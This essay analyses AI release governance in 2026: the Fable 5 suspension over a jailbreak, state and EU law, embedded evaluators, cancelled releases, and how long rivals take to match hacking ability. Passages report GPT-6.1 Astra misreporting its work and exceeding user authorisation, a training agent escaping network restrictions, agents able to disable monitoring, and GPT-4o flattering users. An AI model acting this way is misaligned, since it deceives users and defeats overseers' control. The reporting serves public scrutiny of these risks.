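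These were Anthropic's own tests, but Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis. If weaker public models could do the same things, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers.

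The officials had a reasonable argument for acting before anyone had finished investigating. A bypass that does little harm may show attackers where to look for a worse one, and a short suspension is easy to reverse. But the same argument would justify suspending almost any model, since Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. The government needed a standard for how serious a bypass had to be to justify a suspension, and the industry had not agreed on one.

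Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would make government decisions more predictable, though the companies drafting this one sell the models it would apply to.

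In response to the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the model was too restrictive. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

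Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes the officials' motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The security concern may still have been sincere, but a company on better terms with the government might have had more time to answer the Amazon report before losing access to its customers.

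Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Altman had spoken to Lutnick two days earlier. The government approved the first customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also objected to the arrangement and did not want it to become the normal way to release models, ABC News reports.

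OpenAI nevertheless said it was strengthening safeguards and releasing Sol in phases because it was uncertain what the model might do in combination with other tools. Thirteen days later, it opened the model to the public. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, but the government had just taken a competitor's model offline, so OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in a narrow sense.

Anthropic has since promised government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The partners can test these models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for their approval. The company wants Congress to replace these arrangements with rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

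### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

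SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

A developer does not need California's permission to release a model. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break a promise in its framework, but the company can first weaken or remove the promise, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties.

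New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban, so the final law relies on disclosure and penalties.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that many developers use to show compliance, a company normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market.

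These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do not need approval before launch.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore violating SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards because OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for hacking.

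OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that had both "High" hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

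OpenAI may have intended the framework to be read this way, but it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so the exemption depended on another uncertain judgement. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the launch instead of explaining it afterwards. The complaint has led to no publicly known penalty. The dispute shows that SB 53 will be hard to enforce if developers write their duties loosely and are the first to interpret them.

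California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. He also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

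Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also argues that its safety promises were deceptive. If the court agrees, a developer could face legal consequences for a voluntary promise that no AI law requires. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. A lawsuit can change how a company handles later models, but this one came four months after the break-in.

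### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could solve part of the problem that OpenAI's directors had with the Bing test, since the evaluators would not have to rely entirely on executives to learn what was happening.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

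| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with broad internal access; Anthropic can redact information but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Test models and whether they behave as intended | Limited access and publication rights at first |
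| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
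| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information.

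Anthropic's choice of Faculty raises a conflict of interest. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including owning no shares in the company, among the things an evaluator needs.

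OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Its assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but none has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could discourage employees with the most worrying information from speaking up.

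Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to discuss the conditions of its work essential. Readers still won't learn what OpenAI withheld, but they should be able to tell that the investigation was restricted.

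Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's original pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published conditions support his view that assessors do not have employee-like access. OpenAI says that no standard exists for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

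None of the announced arrangements lets an evaluator block a release. Evaluators can influence a release by persuading the company privately or by publishing criticism that executives, customers or officials take seriously. They have shown some willingness to publish such criticism. In May 2026, before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular that a staff survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR could not require Anthropic to redo the analysis before releasing Fable 5 the following month.

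Evaluators would have more influence if developers had to let them publish an opinion before each major launch. Executives could still go ahead, but they would have to explain publicly why they disagreed. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that will cover how test results affect release decisions. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at the leading companies, which would at least prevent a developer from removing them when their findings became inconvenient.

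## Releases paused, reversed or cancelled

Staged release assumes that the developer may discover a problem, but an evaluator's criticism can prevent harm only if the developer can still change its plans. The developer can delay a release before launch, but to reverse one after launch it needs an older version to restore and users who can manage without the new one.

Companies and reporters use the word "pause" for several different decisions.

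| Decision | What it stops | What it leaves in place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a launch | Public access until a later date | Internal use and the plan to release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
| Withdrawing a released model | Further use on the developer's servers | Harm already done, and any downloaded copies | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| Cancelling a release | Public access to that version | Work on its successors | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
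| Delaying training | The arrival of the next model | Every model that already exists | Anthropic's next model, moved to January 2027 |

In February 2025, shortly before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that he postponed the launch even though he was closing a large investment round and rivals were preparing their own models. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

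### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update flattered users excessively. OpenAI later wrote that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

OpenAI explained the mistake in a post on 2 May. Before the launch, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet had no launch test for it. The update did well in other tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

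The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because people tend to enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. It had therefore used users' approval both as part of the model's training and to decide whether the model was safe to release.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the update for four or five days. OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the older version.

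A slower rollout would have exposed far fewer people to the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. If OpenAI had first released it to 1% of them, about five million people would have had it, and that would probably have been enough for complaints to emerge just as quickly.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users volunteer for an early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

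Withdrawing a model gets harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users complained. A developer that finds a serious fault in a popular model may face the same pressure to keep it available.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to The Wall Street Journal. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name.

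Jain said that the model did not always report accurately what it had done, and that it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. A model trained to persist can treat a missing permission as another obstacle to overcome.

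The cancellation is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests could change a release. OpenAI had a more capable model and a target date, which it gave up because of the results. After the GPT-4o mistake, it had also promised to treat problems including deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. But a model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, and businesses would be reluctant to trust it with long tasks. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by cancelling this release than it would by withholding a reliable model that was good at hacking.

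OpenAI planned to find out why the underlying model had become worse in these respects and to keep refining it, according to Digital Trends. In the meantime, it released a cheaper model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says this model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than they would have for GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It is unclear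 whether OpenAI built it from the same underlying model. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problems, outsiders would need to see GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the two evaluations that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI had also paused training in late September, for a different reason. An agent in a training run had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, so OpenAI stopped that run and paused similar work with its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access. In this case, the change addressed the failure that had caused the pause.

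### Anthropic's release pause and training delay

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. On 30 November, in the essay that introduced the 14-day waiting period for research models, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the pre-training of its next one from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

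The release pause is supposed to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the existing safeguards were not strong enough. Press accounts give no detection rate or test result that would end the pause. Anthropic will decide when its classifiers are good enough, as it did before releasing Fable 5.

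Reports also differ on how much Anthropic has paused. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says the company postponed "some" releases because the models had not met its standards for more capable systems. If the narrower account is right, Anthropic could release another frontier model without ending the pause. Amodei announced the pause only three weeks after Anthropic's last public model release. The previous gap between releases, from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, was almost seven weeks.

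The training delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights from theft and make its models behave more reliably.

Anthropic has described in some detail how it is using the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Smaller research projects are continuing.

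These are substantial changes, and moving senior staff away from building models is a sacrifice. But the number of repairs does not show how secure the remaining systems are, and Anthropic has not said publicly how much progress would be enough to start training. Earlier in the year, it had set clearer conditions for its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old work.

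Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the summer's pauses by asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's November delays are still ad hoc in this sense. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause, and in August it said its safeguards would make a pause unnecessary, but it then chose to delay anyway. Delaying was better than doing the minimum, but it gives outsiders no rule for predicting the company's next decision.

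Investors may also have already known about the training delay that Amodei announced in his essay. Anthropic's stock market filing in October disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a sceptic who accused the company of missing its schedule and then presenting this as "heroic moral restraint". If the two delays are the same, the filing counts against that accusation, because Anthropic had given security as the reason a month before the essay, in a document for which it could be sued.

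### What restraint costs, and whether the cost proves anything

Developers and their supporters often treat giving up money or a lead as evidence that a company's restraint is sincere, reasoning that a company that only wanted publicity would not give up much of either. The best-known example is Anthropic, which finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it for internal safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Time's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision likely cost Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, billions of dollars. Amodei had hoped to avoid setting off a race, but one began anyway. He told Time that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

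Amodei calls the six-week training delay in 2026 substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. These are upper estimates because research continues during the delay and could let Anthropic train the next model faster or better.

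The release pause delays revenue more directly, but Anthropic can afford it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If a postponed model would have raised revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost roughly $560 million, or less than half a percent of those reserves. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear costs for safety. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

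Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were up about 7% when the market opened, and WPXI reports that they closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. For a company worth about $1.3 trillion, this is a gain of around $200 billion. If a developer's restraint is judged sincere only when it costs the owners money, Anthropic's looks doubtful.

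The rise may have had little to do with the delays. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen a long way from their first-day peak, so they could have been recovering. Over the weekend, an unconfirmed rumour had also spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption, though some experts thought the rumour was overblown. Or investors may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very capable, or expected better security to prevent an expensive disaster. They may also have liked Amodei's proposal for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. One day's price change is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

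Anthropic could have gained in other ways too. Nolan notes that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The delays gave the company an answer to these critics, and so a reason to want publicity for the decision. But Anthropic would also have had to delay the training if it were acting purely out of caution.

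Meta has given much less detail to support its claim of restraint. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it supported his argument that companies can police themselves. The claim may be true, but without knowing the original launch date, the problem Meta found or the change it made, outsiders cannot tell a safety delay from an ordinary one.

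Even a large loss of revenue would not show that Meta or Anthropic delayed a release out of caution. A company that misses a deadline through poor planning also loses revenue, and one that fixes a dangerous fault before launch may make more money as a result.

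## What a delay achieves when rivals are close behind

Even a delay made out of real caution may protect nobody if attackers soon get the same capability from a competitor. The useful window runs from the restricted release until attackers can get a comparable capability elsewhere. It can be longer than the replication lag, the time a competitor takes to catch up, because the first competitor to do so may also keep its model from attackers.

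The value of a delay depends on how much defenders fix before rivals catch up. A few weeks may be enough for a company that controls its own software and can update it quickly.

### The window after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It could hardly have trained and tested such a model in the 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, so the work must already have been well advanced.

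The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 completed 16. On 30 April, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten attempts.

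The results changed within weeks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 finished the first simulated attack three times in ten, and a newer version of Mythos Preview six times in ten. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show which model is better at "The Last Ones". If nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, one model or the other would get at least six of them about 37% of the time. The simulation is also easier than an attack on a well-protected company, because nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

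AISI may have tested the models without their usual safeguards. It did so with American models in a later assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI, to measure their full capabilities. The public version of GPT-5.5 had strict safeguards, and OpenAI gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. OpenAI had roughly matched Mythos Preview after 16 days, but the delay was probably useful for longer than that because attackers still needed a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards.

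| Competing model | Availability in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Reason the window may have stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public, 23 April | 16 | Strict safeguards on the public version |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted, 16 July; weights, 27 July | 100; 111 | Weaker than Mythos Preview, especially at writing attack code |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights planned for 28 August | 143 | Still behind the best closed models on broader hacking tests |

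### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model is more likely than a closed one to cut short the benefit of a delay, because users can remove its safeguards. To estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers find an earlier closed model with similar scores and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with several closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

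Newer figures do not clearly continue this trend. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Epoch uses different tests from AISI, so the lag may not have grown. For AI abilities in general, Epoch estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate.

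If open models trail by four to seven months, the first to match Mythos Preview should appear between early August and early November 2026. Epoch's figure for hacking narrows this to between early October and early November. But AISI warns its estimate may not apply to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both were unusually large advances.

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts but did not match the best models overall. On average it reached only step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so attackers could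 probably use its abilities from 16 July, before Moonshot published the weights.

Rivals can also catch up in one ability before another. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview's own lead was clearer in writing attacks than in finding flaws. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. If he is right, Anthropic never had much of a lead in finding flaws and was mainly delaying wider access to a tool for exploiting them.

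Price will not deter attackers for long. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was much less capable at these attacks.

### How long repairs take

By convention, people who find a software flaw keep it private for 90 days. Anthropic explains that if the maintainers patch it sooner, the finders publish the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. The 90 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview ended on 6 July, long after GPT-5.5 appeared but before Kimi K3 did.

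Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch once maintainers had a confirmed report. Adding 45 days for users to update gives 59 days from report to protection. In a 16-day window, maintainers could just about patch a flaw reported on the first day, but many users would still be exposed at the end. A 111-day window would leave enough time to patch any flaw reported by 29 May and for users to update.

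Two weeks is probably too short an estimate for most flaws, because an average of completed repairs leaves out the reports still waiting. By 2 November, maintainers had repaired 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The totals on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard imply that maintainers had repaired 532 since 22 May, or about 99 a month. At that pace, repairing everything already reported would take nearly four more years. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are wrong or describe known flaws. After five months, VulnCheck counted more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones in Anthropic's list.

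An extra month of delay therefore allowed about 100 more repairs in these projects. More maintainers or better reports could have increased the number of repairs per month. Anthropic could influence both but had little control over when its competitors caught up.

Mozilla made much better use of the time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this equally to better models and to improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without Mozilla's engineers would get less from the same access.

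After the Mythos announcement, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws that software companies and researchers disclosed each month rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the rise. The figure also counts flaws found, which remain dangerous to anyone who has not installed the patches.

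AI has made that last step more urgent, because models can turn patches into attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working attacks from them. It built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each of which gave a user with few permissions full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards off, but fewer.

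By late October, Epoch had also used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 to make and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but this does not help if attackers can learn enough from the fix itself. Defenders therefore need to finish installing patches before attackers get models that can do this, because every patch published afterwards can give attackers another target.

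### The argument that holding back is pointless

Some critics argue that a developer achieves nothing by holding back alone, because others will release the same capability anyway. GPT-2's critics said this after two students copied the model. The argument holds only if competitors catch up soon, attackers can use what those competitors release, and the developer's restraint doesn't affect what competitors do.

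OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on one demanding test in about two weeks, and open models follow within months, so any plan that needs several years of exclusive access is unrealistic.

The second premise is weaker. GPT-5.5 would have closed the window in April only if attackers could get past its safeguards. Open models' safeguards are easier to remove, but those models are also less capable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to just over half as long as those the best models can. Attackers with such a model can still do damage, but defenders who start with the stronger model have an advantage while the lag lasts. Many Glasswing partners also had Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement, so their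 head start was longer than 16 days even on the least favourable count.

Competitors also respond to one another. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This looks like a short version of Glasswing, though Z.ai may have had its own reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which still require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to produce an average patch but leaves users almost no time to install it.

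Competitors do not always release everything at once. Z.ai did not, and neither did the groups that withheld their copies of GPT-2. Z.ai adopted some of its rivals' caution but still competed with them on the ability that called for it, training GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws and publishing its scores beside those of American models. A careless release can influence competitors too, since OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

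Restricting a model may slow competitors more directly by preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the American models at hacking, since a competitor would learn little from abilities that Anthropic or OpenAI offers only to vetted users. If this explanation is right, restricted access extends the time before competitors catch up, as well as making use of it.

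The critics have a stronger case when they say the restrictions hurt defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. ORF Middle East, a research organisation, argues that developers drawing up lists of approved users cannot predict who will be attacked next. It also thinks the restrictions have moved the frontier to other developers without reducing attacks. The first point is sound, but the second overstates how much the restrictions contributed to Chinese companies' lead in open models, since DeepSeek was publishing advanced weights more than a year before Glasswing.

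### Whether an announcement speeds up the race

A developer that announces what its model can do may help competitors catch up sooner, because the announcement gives them a target and evidence that they can reach it. OpenAI considered this problem before it launched GPT-4. In the model's 2023 system card, it described "acceleration risk" as the risk that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring more powerful AI sooner.

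OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch, and the way the company sold the model, would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity can have limited effect, particularly when a model offers new abilities that people can easily try. ChatGPT is an obvious example, as it became famous within days of OpenAI introducing it as a research preview in November 2022.

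OpenAI did not wait another six months. It had already spent eight months on safety work, and said that concern about acceleration was one reason. The forecasts contradict the claim that a delay cannot affect competitors, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is. OpenAI published no estimate of the effect's size and called the forecasting method experimental. The forecasts were also for a general-purpose public product, whose success would attract competitors in a way that a restricted security tool might not.

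The system card also predicted that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there. A restricted release could increase that demand too, because governments and companies that cannot get Mythos may turn to models they can download. ORF Middle East recommends that many of them do so.

With Glasswing, Anthropic combined a delayed release with a very public announcement. The announcement gave software companies and governments warning to prepare, but it also showed competitors how valuable these abilities were. Anthropic could have kept the model secret for longer while its partners made repairs. That would have given competitors less to react to, but everyone outside the programme would have had no warning, and a leak could have ended the secrecy at any time.

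## Telling real sequencing from public relations

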